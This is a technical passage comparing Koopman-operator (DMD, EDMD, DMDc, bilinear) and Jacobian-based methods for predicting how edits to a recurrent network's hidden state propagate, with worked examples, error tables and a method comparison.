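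Residual DMD tests each eigenvalue against the recorded next states. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, apply it to several fluid flows. Take a row vector w with wK = λw. The corresponding candidate eigenfunction is φ(h) = wψ(h), and its relative residual is

res(λ, φ) = √( Σᵢ |φ(hᵢ′) − λφ(hᵢ)|² / Σᵢ |φ(hᵢ)|² )

The residual is 0 if φ is multiplied by exactly λ at every recorded step. Checking wK = λw instead would reveal nothing about the network, because every eigenvector of K satisfies it. For real λ and w, the squared residual is also

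(wLwᵀ − 2λwAwᵀ + λ²wGwᵀ) / wGwᵀ

where G and A are the matrices from EDMD and L is the average of ψ(h′)ψ(h′)ᵀ. The test therefore requires only one additional matrix.

Consider again the DMD fit to x₁′ = 0.9x₁, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + x₁². Its eigenvalues were 0.9 and 0.389. The eigenfunction for 0.9 is x₁, with a residual of 0. For 0.389 it is x₂ − 1.967x₁, and the test gives:

| Recorded pairs | Residual for 0.389 |
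|---|---|
| Three pairs starting from (1, 0) | 0.010 |
| Three pairs starting from (−1, 0) | 0.71 |

The spurious eigenvalue passes with a residual of 1% on the pairs used for the fit but clearly fails on the other trajectory. The correct eigenfunction, x₂ − x₁²/0.31 with eigenvalue 0.5, has a residual of 0 on both. Before relying on a mode to predict interventions, one should therefore compute its residual on edited states as well as natural ones.

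Colbrook and colleagues discard eigenvalues whose residual exceeds a chosen threshold and rebuild the mode decomposition from the rest. They also found that, with a small dictionary, ranking modes by residual gave better accuracy than ranking them by the size of their eigenvalues. Discarding a mode can remove part of an intervention's real effect, so it helps to check first whether the intervention changes that mode.

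One can also train an encoder to make the residuals small. Coote and Colbrook do this and also penalize nearly duplicate observables, which would make the fit unstable. Their squared one-step error for the oscillator fell from 0.5% to 0.008%, and the spurious eigenvalues disappeared. Sakata and colleagues trained the same type of encoder to minimize either the residuals or the one-step prediction error in the lifted space. Training on residuals gave lower median rollout errors for all six systems and all five dictionary sizes. Making the dictionary 16 times larger reduced the error by 10–76% with residual training and by 2–52% with prediction training. The comparison is not entirely even, because rollouts with the full matrix from prediction training diverged, so Sakata and colleagues had to use a matrix of restricted rank instead.

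### What a small residual does not guarantee

When there are as many independent observables as recorded pairs, the fit is automatically perfect and every residual is zero. Colbrook and colleagues therefore choose the dictionary using one set of recordings and compute the residuals on another. Kernel methods often start with as many observables as recorded pairs. Herwig and colleagues derive a different residual for kernels, which can rule eigenvalues out, but a small value doesn't confirm that an eigenvalue is genuine.

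Small residuals also add up, with a residual of ε leading to an error of order kε after k steps (*Beyond expectations*, 2023). With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the error may be larger than the mode from step 17, when kε first exceeds 0.9ᵏ. This estimate also assumes that a step doesn't enlarge observables, which can be false for a network that contracts towards a fixed point.

Coote and Colbrook warn that a small residual is weaker evidence for non-normal operators, which do not have a full set of mutually orthogonal eigenfunctions. For example, the only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0, 1000) and (0, 0) is 0, but the matrix maps (1, 0.0005) to (0.5, 0), which is almost half the original vector. The value 0.5 would therefore pass the test as an eigenvalue, with a residual of 0.00025. Networks that forget their past usually have non-normal operators.

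Drmač (2026), in *On residual bounds of the EDMD solution to the eigenvalue problem*, argues that the link between small residuals and accurate forecasts along a trajectory is still incomplete. He proposes to complete it through shadowing, showing that a forecast stays close to a true trajectory from a slightly different starting state. Shadowing would be less reassuring for a small edit because, even if the edited and unedited forecasts each follow a true trajectory, the difference between them may be wrong if their starting states are off by as much as the edit itself.

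*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024) proves that no method can reliably determine whether a system has any eigenvalue other than 1 just by taking more data, even if the system is smooth, invertible and volume-preserving. Methods that first let the amount of data grow and then the dictionary can sometimes solve problems that more data alone cannot, but *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (2025) notes that reversing the order of these limits can change the answer. For kernel spaces, *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves that even two successive limits are not always enough to find the approximate eigenvalues. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze.

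## How accurate is it beside Jacobian methods?

Jacobian methods don't need a dictionary. The Jacobian J at a hidden state is the matrix of partial derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one, so Jδ approximates the effect of a small edit δ one step later. To predict further ahead, one can multiply the exact Jacobians along the unedited run, or use the Jacobian at a fixed point for every step. Someone without the weights can estimate Jacobians from recordings. These methods differ greatly in accuracy, so how well a Koopman model compares depends on which one is used.

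### Multiplying Jacobians along a run

Let J₀ be the Jacobian at the state hₜ with the input that arrives there, J₁ the Jacobian one step later in the unedited run, and so on. The predicted effect after k steps is

Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀δ

Each Jacobian uses the actual input at its step, so the product doesn't average over words and padding as KANN's matrix does.

The Jacobian product requires the weights, and for a single edit it takes as much computation as rerunning the network, about 6.6 million multiplications for 100 steps of a plain 256-unit network. If the target is one output score v·h, backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training, reduces the work for repeated edits. It starts with the row vector v and multiplies by the last Jacobian first. The result is a row of 256 numbers, and each further edit at the same state then takes 256 multiplications.

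A Koopman model's row vector vCKᵏ works from any starting state, whereas backpropagation has to compute a new row for each starting state and sequence of inputs. Each new row takes a forward and backward pass, or about 13 million multiplications. With 1,000 candidate edits per state, that adds 13,000 multiplications per edit, which is still about 1/500 of the computation needed to rerun the network for each one. The computational case for K is therefore strongest when there are a few edits at each of a very large number of states.

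### Why the size of the edit matters

Write the edit as δ = εu, where u has length 1 and ε is the size of the edit. Let D be the product of the k Jacobians. The Taylor expansion of the true effect is

true effect = εDu + ε²q + …

where the vector q comes from the second derivatives of the k-step map. The exact product predicts εDu. Its relative error is therefore about ε|q|/|Du|, which goes to zero as the edit shrinks (unless Du is itself zero).

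A Koopman model predicts CKᵏ(ψ(h + εu) − ψ(h)). For a small edit this is approximately εD̂u, where

D̂ = CKᵏψ′(h)

and ψ′(h) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the observables. As ε goes to zero, the relative error tends to

|(D̂ − D)u| / |Du|

As an edit gets smaller, the relative error in its predicted effect approaches a constant. If the Koopman model's derivative is off by 15% in the direction of the edit, its prediction for an edit a thousand times smaller is still off by about 15%. The same applies to any other model used in place of the network.

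The surrogate can be more accurate than Jacobian methods for large edits. If it forecasts both the edited and the unedited run to within a distance e, its error in the predicted effect is at most 2e, whatever the size of the edit. With e = 0.05, the error is at most 10% of an effect of length 1, but it could be ten times an effect of length 0.01.

Consider again the system x₁′ = 0.9x₁, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + x₁², started at (1, 0) with 0.5 added to x₁. The effects on x₂ are:

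| Steps after the edit | True effect | Product of Jacobians | Exact lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.6375 | 1.31 | 1.6375 |

The Jacobian prediction is 20% too small at both steps and stays that way at every later step, because the part it misses evolves in the same way as the part it includes. With an edit of 0.05, the error would be 2.4%.

This example favours the lift because the lift's dictionary contains the exact nonlinear term in the rule. But even plain DMD, whose dictionary lacks that term, is sometimes more accurate than the Jacobian here. Subtracting 1 from x₁ lowers x₂ by 1 at the next step, while the Jacobian predicts a drop of 2 and the DMD matrix fitted earlier predicts a drop of 1.005. DMD does well because it effectively draws a straight line from the origin to the recorded states near x₁ = 1, and this edit moves the state from one end of that line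 to the other.

A fairer example is a single unit with the rule h′ = tanh(h) and a dictionary containing only h and h³. If the recorded states cover the range from −2 to 2 evenly, least squares gives the approximation h′ ≈ 0.866h − 0.106h³. The true slope at h = 0 is 1. For edits made at h = 0, the relative errors one step later are:

| Edit | Jacobian | EDMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003% | 13% |
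| 0.1 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 107% | 8% |
| 3 | 201% | 125% |

The Jacobian is more accurate for edits up to about 0.5, and EDMD is more accurate for larger ones. EDMD scores almost perfectly at 1 only because its fitted curve happens to cross the true one near there. At 3, the edited state lies outside the recorded range, and both methods do worse than predicting no effect.

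One can combine the two by using the exact Jacobian for the linear part of the effect and the lift only for the curvature:

Dδ + CKᵏ(ψ(h + δ) − ψ(h) − ψ′(h)δ)

In the example, combining the Jacobian with EDMD predicts δ − 0.106δ³. The error approaches zero as edits get smaller, and it is 5% at δ = 0.5 and 17% at δ = 1, compared with 8% and 31% for the Jacobian alone. The combination is less accurate than EDMD alone at δ = 1, so it is mainly useful when edit sizes vary.

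A Jacobian can also miss an effect entirely. The kick neurons that Torre and colleagues found output nothing while their summed input is negative, so their derivatives there are zero. The product therefore predicts no effect through these neurons, however large the edit. Anyone with access to the network can easily check whether an edit is small enough for the product to work by rerunning the network with δ and with δ/2 and seeing whether the effect halves.

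For larger edits, the exact effect equals the *average* Jacobian product along the straight line from h to h + δ, multiplied by δ. In the two-unit example, the derivative of x₁² rises from 2 to 3 as x₁ goes from 1 to 1.5. Its average is 2.5, and multiplying that by the edit of 0.5 gives the true effect of 1.25. Computing this average with the network's weights would take several passes, so rerunning the network is simpler. The average is more useful to someone who has only a model of the Jacobian.

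### Linearising at fixed points

Using the Jacobian J* at a fixed point for every step gives the prediction (J*)ᵏδ, which has the same form as plain DMD's prediction. J* is exact for small edits at the fixed point, while the DMD matrix is fitted to minimise the average error over all the recorded states.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed this approach for trained recurrent networks. They ran the network to collect typical states, then searched numerically from each one for a nearby state where the network moves as slowly as possible. The state found is a fixed point if its speed is zero and a slow point if its speed is merely low, though a slow point can serve the same purpose.

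They give two conditions for a linear approximation near such a point. For a displacement δ, the linear term must be larger than the leftover drift at the point, which rules out very small displacements, and larger than the quadratic term, which rules out very large ones. Only the upper limit matters when predicting an intervention's effect, because the drift is the same in the runs with and without the intervention and cancels when they are compared.

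The linear approximation can hold far from a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. Its activity circled far from any fixed point, but the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for all 51 frequencies, and the eigenvalues at the fixed points predicted the frequencies well.

A single linearisation is often not enough, however. A 1,000-unit network that stores three bits had 26 fixed points, each with its own Jacobian. In another test, Sussillo and Barak took a 100-unit network that averages the last two input pulses and replaced it with linear systems at 2,000 slow points, always using the one nearest to the current state. At each new pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous value to a second position in memory. The linear systems had a mean squared error of 0.0067 when storing the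 new value and 0.074, about 11 times as large, when moving the previous one.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, it found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Positive words push the state towards one end of the curve, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it.

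Their linear model also predicts the effect of an input. If Jᵢₙ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the input, a word x contributes

(J*)ᵏJᵢₙx

to the hidden state k steps later. Replacing x with x̃ should therefore change the state by (J*)ᵏJᵢₙ(x̃ − x). The slowest mode of J* lasts for about 1,000 words and the next two for about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a word near the beginning affects the final classification mostly through these few modes.

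In this model, the contributions of different words add up, so the effect of "not bad" is the effect of "not" plus the effect of "bad". This is wrong if "not" reverses the word after it. One remedy is to linearise at different states. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens only the next word and "not" reverses words over four steps. It examines the Jacobians at the fixed points closest to the states that follow each of these words. Both Jacobians have the slow mode that accumulates sentiment, along with faster modes that correspond to the word's temporary effect.

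Networks with more classes need more dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which builds on the same approach, reports that the fixed points for N classes typically form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested their linearisation around the nearest fixed point by predicting each next state from the true current state. The error was about 10% of the state's length, which is better than KANN's 31% on film reviews. However, the networks and datasets were different, and only the linearisation received the current word as input.

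Over many steps, the linear model's small errors accumulated and its trajectory diverged from the true one. It also classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem was the particular matrix that the Jacobian provides rather than linearity itself. This is a limited argument for fitting K to whole trajectories, because the trained linear model learned from the reviews' labels and may process reviews quite differently from the LSTM. Naiman and Azencot's digit task is more direct evidence, since there a fitted K remained accurate in a rollout while a fixed-point Jacobian failed.

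### Training a network together with its linear approximation

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo tried to remove the accumulating errors by changing how the network is trained. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), they train a recurrent network alongside a second system that has its own state a. At each step, a small neural network looks at a and chooses an expansion point e, which should be a nearby fixed point. The system then takes one linear step around it:

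a′ = e + J(e)(a − e) + Jᵢₙ(e)(x − x*)

Here J(e) and Jᵢₙ(e) are the recurrent network's own Jacobians at e, and x* is a reference input, usually zero.

The training loss has four terms. Two train the recurrent network and the linear system, respectively, to perform the task. Another penalises expansion points that are not fixed points, and the last penalises differences between the two systems' states.

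Smith and colleagues compared this with ordinary fixed-point linearisation on two tasks. In the three-bit memory task, the network has to remember the most recent nonzero value of three separate inputs. In the integration task, it receives two noisy signals and has to add up whichever one a context signal selects. The relative errors, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Task and network | Nearest fixed point, one-step prediction | Jacobian switching system, whole trial |
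|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory, 100-unit GRU | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| Integration, 128-unit plain network | 38.5% | 0.9% |

The ordinary method was less accurate even though it had an advantage in the comparison. It received the true state before every prediction, because its trajectories would otherwise have diverged, while the switching system ran through each trial on its own predictions. The ordinary method also has no rule for choosing which fixed point to use for a given state. Smith and colleagues used the nearest one, which isn't necessarily the best.

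The improvement comes partly from changing the network itself. In the memory task, joint training produced a different arrangement of fixed points from ordinary training, even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of a GRU that had already learned the task. The integration network's solution changed much less. Because joint training may change the network, the method can't be relied on to predict how an existing network responds to edits.

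Smith and colleagues also used the method in a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The expansion points varied slightly, but the Jacobian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial. One linear system was enough for that network, so a single K without nonlinear observables might have worked too.

None of these experiments measured the effect of an edit. An edit can change which expansion point the system uses, so its predictions need not be proportional to δ, whereas predictions from a single fixed-point Jacobian would be. But each step requires the expansion network as well as the Jacobians, so a prediction takes more computation than rerunning the original network. The benefit is a simpler explanation of what the network does.

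### Estimating Jacobians from recordings

Someone without the weights has to estimate the Jacobian from recorded states. A natural approach is to train a model to forecast the next state and then differentiate the model, but the derivatives can be inaccurate even when the forecasts are accurate. For example, cos(nx)/n approaches zero as n grows, yet its derivative, −sin(nx), still oscillates between −1 and 1.

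Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation*, a paper they revised in May 2026, therefore train a neural network to output the Jacobian itself. They call the method JacobianODE. It assumes that the state changes continuously at a rate f(h), and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The training procedure has four main steps:

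1. Estimate the rate f at a starting state from 15 consecutive recorded states and the current model of J.
2. Find the rate at any other state by adding up J along a straight line between the two states. This is the same averaging that gave the exact effect of a large edit above.
3. Use these rates to forecast the next ten states.
4. Adjust the model of J to reduce the forecast error.

During training, the procedure also moves each predicted state part of the way towards the recorded one, which keeps the forecasts from diverging.

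Forecasts alone don't fully determine J, because recorded trajectories show how the rate changes along the path but not across it. Eisen and colleagues add a loop-closure loss to constrain the other directions. Each row of a true Jacobian is the gradient of one component of f, so integrating the Jacobian around any closed loop gives the net change in f, which is zero. The loss penalises nonzero totals around loops that connect 20 randomly chosen recorded states.

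They compared JacobianODE with a neural ODE, which is a neural network that learns f and is then differentiated, and with local linear regressions that give nearby states more weight. The score is the square root of the summed squared errors over all entries of the Jacobian. With 1% noise in the training data, the average errors were:

| System | Dimensions | JacobianODE | Neural ODE | Local regression |
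|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 21.9 |
| Lorenz-96 | 12 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 28.7 |
| Lorenz-96 | 32 | 8.7 | 16.8 | 47.1 |
| Lorenz-96 | 64 | 30.9 | 45.5 | 66.4 |
| Trained recurrent network | 128 | 188.5 | 294.0 | 301.5 |

The recurrent network is the most relevant case. JacobianODE and the neural ODE both forecast its states ten steps ahead with an R² of 0.998. But for the entries of the Jacobian, R² was 0.59 for JacobianODE and −0.0008 for the neural ODE, so the neural ODE's estimates were no better than guessing the average entry every time. A Koopman model could also forecast this well and still estimate the Jacobian poorly.

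The recordings probably explain much of this failure. The network's states varied in effectively 13.5 of its 128 dimensions, while its Jacobians had an effective rank of about 106, so most directions one could push the network in hardly appeared in the data. More noise sometimes helped, presumably because it moved the states off their usual paths. For example, JacobianODE's error fell from 188.5 with 1% noise to 166.8 with 5%.

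JacobianODE's error of 166.8 is still 57% of the neural ODE's error, so JacobianODE's predictions for small edits could be substantially wrong. Small errors in J also compound over many steps, as errors in K do.

The loop-closure loss is important, but a simpler penalty sometimes does better. With 10% noise, the errors were:

| Version of JacobianODE | Lorenz system | Trained recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
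| With the loop-closure loss | 6.5 | 180.1 |
| Without it | 58.2 | 313.3 |
| With a penalty on large Jacobians instead | 9.6 | 163.7 |

A larger neural ODE with 51 million parameters nearly matched JacobianODE on the recurrent network at this noise level, with an error of 184.2. At 5% noise its error was still 275.8. It also computed Jacobians much more slowly.

Eisen and colleagues then used the estimated Jacobians to intervene in the recurrent network, which receives two colours and, after a delay, reports the one that a later cue selects. Half of its 128 units form a "visual" area that receives the input, and the other half form a "cognitive" area that produces the output. They aimed to make the network report a particular wrong colour by adding signals only to the visual area.

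They chose these signals with a standard control algorithm that predicts a trajectory, linearises around it with the Jacobians, improves the signals and repeats. The target was the average hidden state from trials in which the colour that was wrong on the current trial was the correct answer. With JacobianODE, the network output the target colour almost as often as with the true Jacobians. JacobianODE did much better than the other fitted models, including the neural ODE.

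This experiment is useful evidence because it changes the state of a trained recurrent network. But it measures whether the algorithm reached its target, and doesn't directly compare predicted effects with true ones.

The baselines included no lifted Koopman model. The control experiment did include a single linear model fitted by regression, which is close to plain DMD, but nobody tested whether EDMD with a good dictionary would have done better. The closest comparison to EDMD is an echo state network, which uses fixed random recurrent units and fits only a linear output layer. On the Lorenz system, its forecasts were about as accurate as JacobianODE's, but its Jacobian error was 85.8, compared with 3.3 for JacobianODE. This result is hard to apply to EDMD because extracting a Jacobian from an echo state network requires inverting a matrix that has no unique inverse, whereas with EDMD one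 can differentiate the observables.

### Adding derivatives to the Koopman fit

A Koopman fit can also include derivatives directly. Jackson, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition*, do this with a method they call JDMD. Leaving out the terms for control inputs, it minimises

(1 − α) Σᵢ |ψ(hᵢ′) − Kψ(hᵢ)|² + α Σᵢ |CKψ′(hᵢ) − Jᵢ|²

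The first sum is the usual one-step error. The second compares the model's Jacobian at each recorded state with a reference Jacobian Jᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two sums. K appears only linearly inside the squares, so fitting K is still an ordinary least-squares problem.

Jackson and colleagues worked with simulated vehicles and robots, and took the reference Jacobians from simplified physical models that were partly wrong. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the simplified model ignored friction between the cart and the floor. With friction coefficients of up to 0.3, JDMD produced a working controller from two training trajectories every time, while EDMD needed between 3 and 19. From 0.4 upwards EDMD failed, while JDMD needed 3 trajectories at 0.4, 7 at 0.5 and 12 at 0.6.

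In simulation, JDMD returned a quadrotor to its target from 80% of starting positions, compared with 18% for EDMD. The simplified model alone succeeded from 82%, so JDMD's high success rate may come more from that model than from the Koopman lift. Adding the recorded data did reduce the median tracking error in successful runs, from 0.30 to 0.11.

The result most relevant to interventions comes from a simulated aeroplane landing, where JDMD trained on 8 trajectories made worse long forecasts than EDMD trained on 24. JDMD's forecast error was around 1.5 in 74% of tests, compared with 25% for EDMD. But JDMD had more accurate Jacobians and followed the planned path more closely. Jackson and colleagues conclude that forecast error is a poor way to judge a model meant for control.

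The conclusion doesn't fully carry over to predicting the effects of edits. A controller measures the true state at every step, so it only has to predict the effects of small adjustments over a short period. A prediction of what one edit will do 100 steps later isn't corrected by new measurements along the way, so it requires both derivatives and long-term dynamics to be accurate.

Automatic differentiation can compute exact reference Jacobians for an artificial recurrent network from its weights. But each state of a 256-unit network contributes 65,536 derivatives, so Naiman and Azencot's 63,936 pairs would add 4.2 billion equations. Comparing derivatives along only a few random directions at each state would take less computation. This is almost the same as fitting K to the differences between paired runs, as suggested earlier, with very small edits separating the runs.

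Including derivatives in the fit can't make up for a weak dictionary. In the tanh example, giving the two error terms equal weight reduces the typical derivative error over the whole range from 0.15 to 0.12. But at h = 0 the fitted slope falls from 0.866 to 0.816, further from the true value of 1. Two observables can't match the slope everywhere, so the fit loses accuracy at zero as it gains accuracy elsewhere. The penalty also covers only one-step derivatives, so errors can still build up over repeated multiplication by K.

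### Which method to use

When the weights are available, the exact product of Jacobians is the natural choice for small edits, and rerunning the network is best for a few large ones. A Koopman model is most useful for many moderate or large edits spread over many states, or for describing the dynamics in terms of decay times. When the weights aren't available, JacobianODE has the best results so far on a trained recurrent network, though it hasn't been compared with EDMD.

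| Method | Access needed | Cost | Size of edit | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the network | Weights and inputs | One run per edit | Any | Any |
| Exact Jacobian product | Weights and inputs | Two passes per starting state and output score, then very little per edit | Small | Any, while the edited run stays close to the unedited one |
| Fixed-point linearisation | Weights | One search for fixed points, then matrix powers | Small, near the fixed point | Short, because errors accumulate |
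| Jacobian switching system | Ability to retrain the network | Joint training, then more than a rerun per edit | Untested | Whole trials, tested without edits |
| JacobianODE | Recordings | About 40 minutes of training on one GPU for 128 units | Small; larger edits untested | Ten-step forecasts tested |
| Plain DMD | Recordings | One regression, then very little per edit | Any size if the dynamics are nearly linear | Depends on the accuracy of the slow eigenvalues |
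| EDMD | Recordings | One regression, then one lift per edit | Moderate or large, within the recorded region | Limited by accumulating errors |
| JDMD | Recordings and reference Jacobians | A larger regression, then one lift per edit | Small to moderate | Tested mainly with feedback at every step |

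## What goes wrong when inputs drive the network strongly?

Most recurrent networks receive a new input at every step, and consecutive inputs often resemble each other. A fit that leaves the inputs out can turn this resemblance into memory that the network doesn't have. Take a single unit that halves its value at each step and adds the input u:

h′ = 0.5h + u

Suppose each input is 0.9 times the previous one plus some fresh random noise. The unit itself forgets quickly. If we add 1 to h, half of the edit is left after one step and 0.001 after ten. But when h is large, the recent inputs were probably large, so the current input is probably large too. A least-squares fit of h′ to h alone therefore gives a slope above 0.5. If the true eigenvalue is a and consecutive inputs have correlation ρ, the fitted eigenvalue with plenty of data is

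(a + ρ) / (1 + aρ)

In this example, the fitted model multiplies the edit by 1.4/1.45, or 0.966, at each step. It therefore predicts that 0.70 of the edit remains after ten steps, about 700 times the true effect. It also predicts that the edit takes 131 steps to decay to 1% of its initial size, when it actually takes 7.

More data doesn't correct the fitted eigenvalue, and checking one-step forecasts doesn't reveal the error, because no other linear forecast from h alone is more accurate. Even a unit with no memory (a = 0), which just copies its input, gets an eigenvalue of 0.9. If a = 0.5 and the inputs are independent from one step to the next, the formula correctly gives 0.5. KANN discards its inputs, so some of its slow modes may describe the reviews rather than the network.

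### Fitting a separate matrix for the input

Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, solve this problem by fitting two matrices at once:

h′ ≈ Kh + Bu

Put the recorded inputs in a matrix Υ whose columns line up with those of X and Y, and stack X on top of Υ to form Ω. The least-squares solution is

[K B] = YΩ⁺

In the one-unit example, two recorded pairs are enough to recover the coefficients 0.5 for h and 1 for u, unless the ratio of h to u is the same in both pairs. If B is known, one can subtract the input's contribution first, which gives K = (Y − BΥ)X⁺. One can use a nonlinear dictionary by replacing h with ψ(h).

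For large systems, Proctor and colleagues use two singular value decompositions. They use the decomposition of Ω to compute the regression and the decomposition of Y to find a smaller set of coordinates for the state. The leading directions of Ω can't serve as these coordinates because they mix states with inputs.

Inputs that the edited and unedited runs share still cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other, so DMDc improves the predicted effect of a state edit only by giving a better estimate of K.

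DMDc works only if the inputs vary enough. A constant input can't be distinguished from a constant offset. A sine wave is better, but once the initial state has faded, every unit of a linear network follows a sine wave of the same frequency. These waves are all combinations of one sine and one cosine, so the data determine only two coefficients per unit. Two are enough for the single unit above, but each unit in a two-unit network needs three. Control engineers call an input persistently exciting of order L if windows of L consecutive inputs span all L dimensions. A constant has order 1 and a sine wave has order 2.

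The inputs also must not be a linear function of the state, as they were in Wu's regulated system, where dither was needed to determine B. And the recorded inputs must be accurate. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, derive what happens in the scalar case when noise contaminates them. The fitted input weight shrinks, and the fitted eigenvalue absorbs some of the input's influence. For the one-unit example, their formulas give:

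| Noise variance as a share of input variance | Fitted eigenvalue | Fitted input weight | Predicted share of an edit left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.638 | 0.70 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Inputs left out | 0.966 | – | 0.70 |

A researcher who runs an artificial network knows its inputs exactly. The problem arises when someone replaces them with a rough proxy, such as a sentiment score for each word instead of the word vector the network received.

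### When the input controls how much the network remembers

DMDc assumes that the input adds something to the state without changing how the state evolves. Gated networks violate this assumption by design. An LSTM's state includes a cell vector c, which it updates by

c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ c̃

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The candidate c̃ is new content, the input gate i determines how much of it enters, and the forget gate f determines how much of the old cell vector stays. The forget gate is

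f = σ(W_f u + U_f h + b_f)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. So the input u determines, in part, what fraction of an edit to c survives the step.

Suppose a cell receives one of two inputs at random at each step. One sets the forget gate to 0.95 and the other sets it to 0.2. After three inputs of the first kind, 86% of an edit remains, but after three of the second kind, less than 1% remains. DMDc fits the average gate, 0.575, and predicts 19% in both cases. This is correct on average over random input sequences, but too low for the first sequence and too high for the second.

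*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* applies DMDc to an LSTM that forecasts a building's electricity use. The network has two layers of 128 units, and each layer gets its own fit, with the first layer's hidden state as the second layer's input. The combined linear model gives a bound on how much a disturbance to the inputs can change the final hidden state. The bound uses the largest amplification of any frequency, the maximum over ω of the largest singular value of

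C(e^(iω)I − K)⁻¹B

where C selects the last layer's hidden state. For the unit at the start of this section, the largest amplification is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which a constant disturbance reaches. With the wrong eigenvalue of 0.966 and the same B, it would be 29. The bound is only guaranteed for the linear model, and a disturbance that opens a forget gate in the real LSTM could have a larger effect.

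Strong inputs also change the effect of an edit in networks without gates. If h′ = tanh(0.9h + u), a small edit at h = 0 shrinks to 90% of its size in one step when u = 0, but to 6% when u = 2, because tanh is nearly flat at 2. Additivity is a reasonable approximation if the inputs are weak or stay close to a typical value.

### Matrices that depend on the input

A bilinear model adds products of inputs and observables:

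ψ(h′) ≈ Kψ(h) + Bu + Σⱼ uⱼHⱼψ(h)

The bilinear model has one N × N matrix Hⱼ for each component uⱼ of the input. As *Efficient Optimal Path Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Koopman MPC* (2025) explains, fitting the model is still a least-squares problem, with the products uⱼψ(h) as extra regressors. If every Hⱼ is zero, the model reduces to DMDc. If we code the two inputs in the gate example as 1 and −1, the forget gate is exactly 0.575 + 0.375u, so the bilinear model predicts the edit's decay correctly for every sequence.

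Define M(u) = K + Σⱼ uⱼHⱼ. If both runs receive the same inputs, the predicted effect of an edit at step t is

C M(uₜ₊ₖ₋₁) ⋯ M(uₜ₊₁) M(uₜ) (ψ(h + δ) − ψ(h))

Nonlinear dictionaries often need products of the input and the observables even when the input simply adds to the state. In the earlier example with x₁′ = 0.9x₁ + u and x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + x₁², the next value of x₁² contains 1.8ux₁ and u². If we treat u² as a second input, the model needs only one extra matrix, with a single nonzero entry of 1.8, to be exact. Suppose the system starts at (1, 0) and we add 0.5 to x₁. Without input, this raises x₂ by 1.6375 after two steps. If u = 1 at the first step, both with and without the change to x₁, the effect is 2.5375. DMDc with the same three observables predicts the same effect whether or not there is input.

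Bruder, Fu and Vasudevan (2020), in *Advantages of Bilinear Koopman Realizations for the Modeling and Control of Systems*, explain why bilinear models suit many physical systems. They consider continuous-time systems that are control-affine, meaning that the state changes at the rate F₀(h) + Σⱼ uⱼFⱼ(h). By the chain rule, any observable g then changes at the rate

∇g · F₀ + Σⱼ uⱼ(∇g · Fⱼ)

where ∇g is the gradient of g. Each of the dot products depends only on the state. A dictionary that can represent every function of the state can therefore represent them all, and the result is a bilinear model, though it may need infinitely many observables. For a model like DMDc to be exact, each ∇g · Fⱼ would have to be constant, and there may be no dictionary for which this is true. A larger dictionary may therefore fail to improve a model with additive inputs. In a simulated robot arm, the bilinear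 model predicted the motion better than the additive one and took less computation than a fully nonlinear one. *K-PWM* (2026) and *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) also favour bilinear models for control.

The argument only partly applies to recurrent networks, which update in discrete steps and usually apply a tanh or sigmoid to their inputs. According to *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026), some exact lifted models are polynomial in the input, as with u² above. A model of this kind can only approximate a sigmoid gate.

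For example, suppose a forget gate equals σ(2 + 2u) and u takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. The gate's values are then 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. A bilinear model fits a straight line to them, which gives 0.55, 0.79 and 1.03 if the recorded cell values are centred on zero and unrelated to u. After ten steps with u = 1, the model predicts that an edit to the cell has grown by 33%, when it has actually shrunk by 17%.

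If there are only a few possible inputs, one can avoid this by fitting a separate matrix and offset for each. For larger sets of inputs, a small neural network can compute the matrix from u. Selective state-space layers use a similar input-dependent update. But the forget gate also depends on h, and capturing that dependence still requires nonlinear observables.

These models can be very large. With 256 observables, word vectors of 300 numbers and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the sizes are:

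| Model | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|
| DMDc | 142,336 |
| Bilinear | 19.8 million |
| One matrix and offset per word | 658 million |

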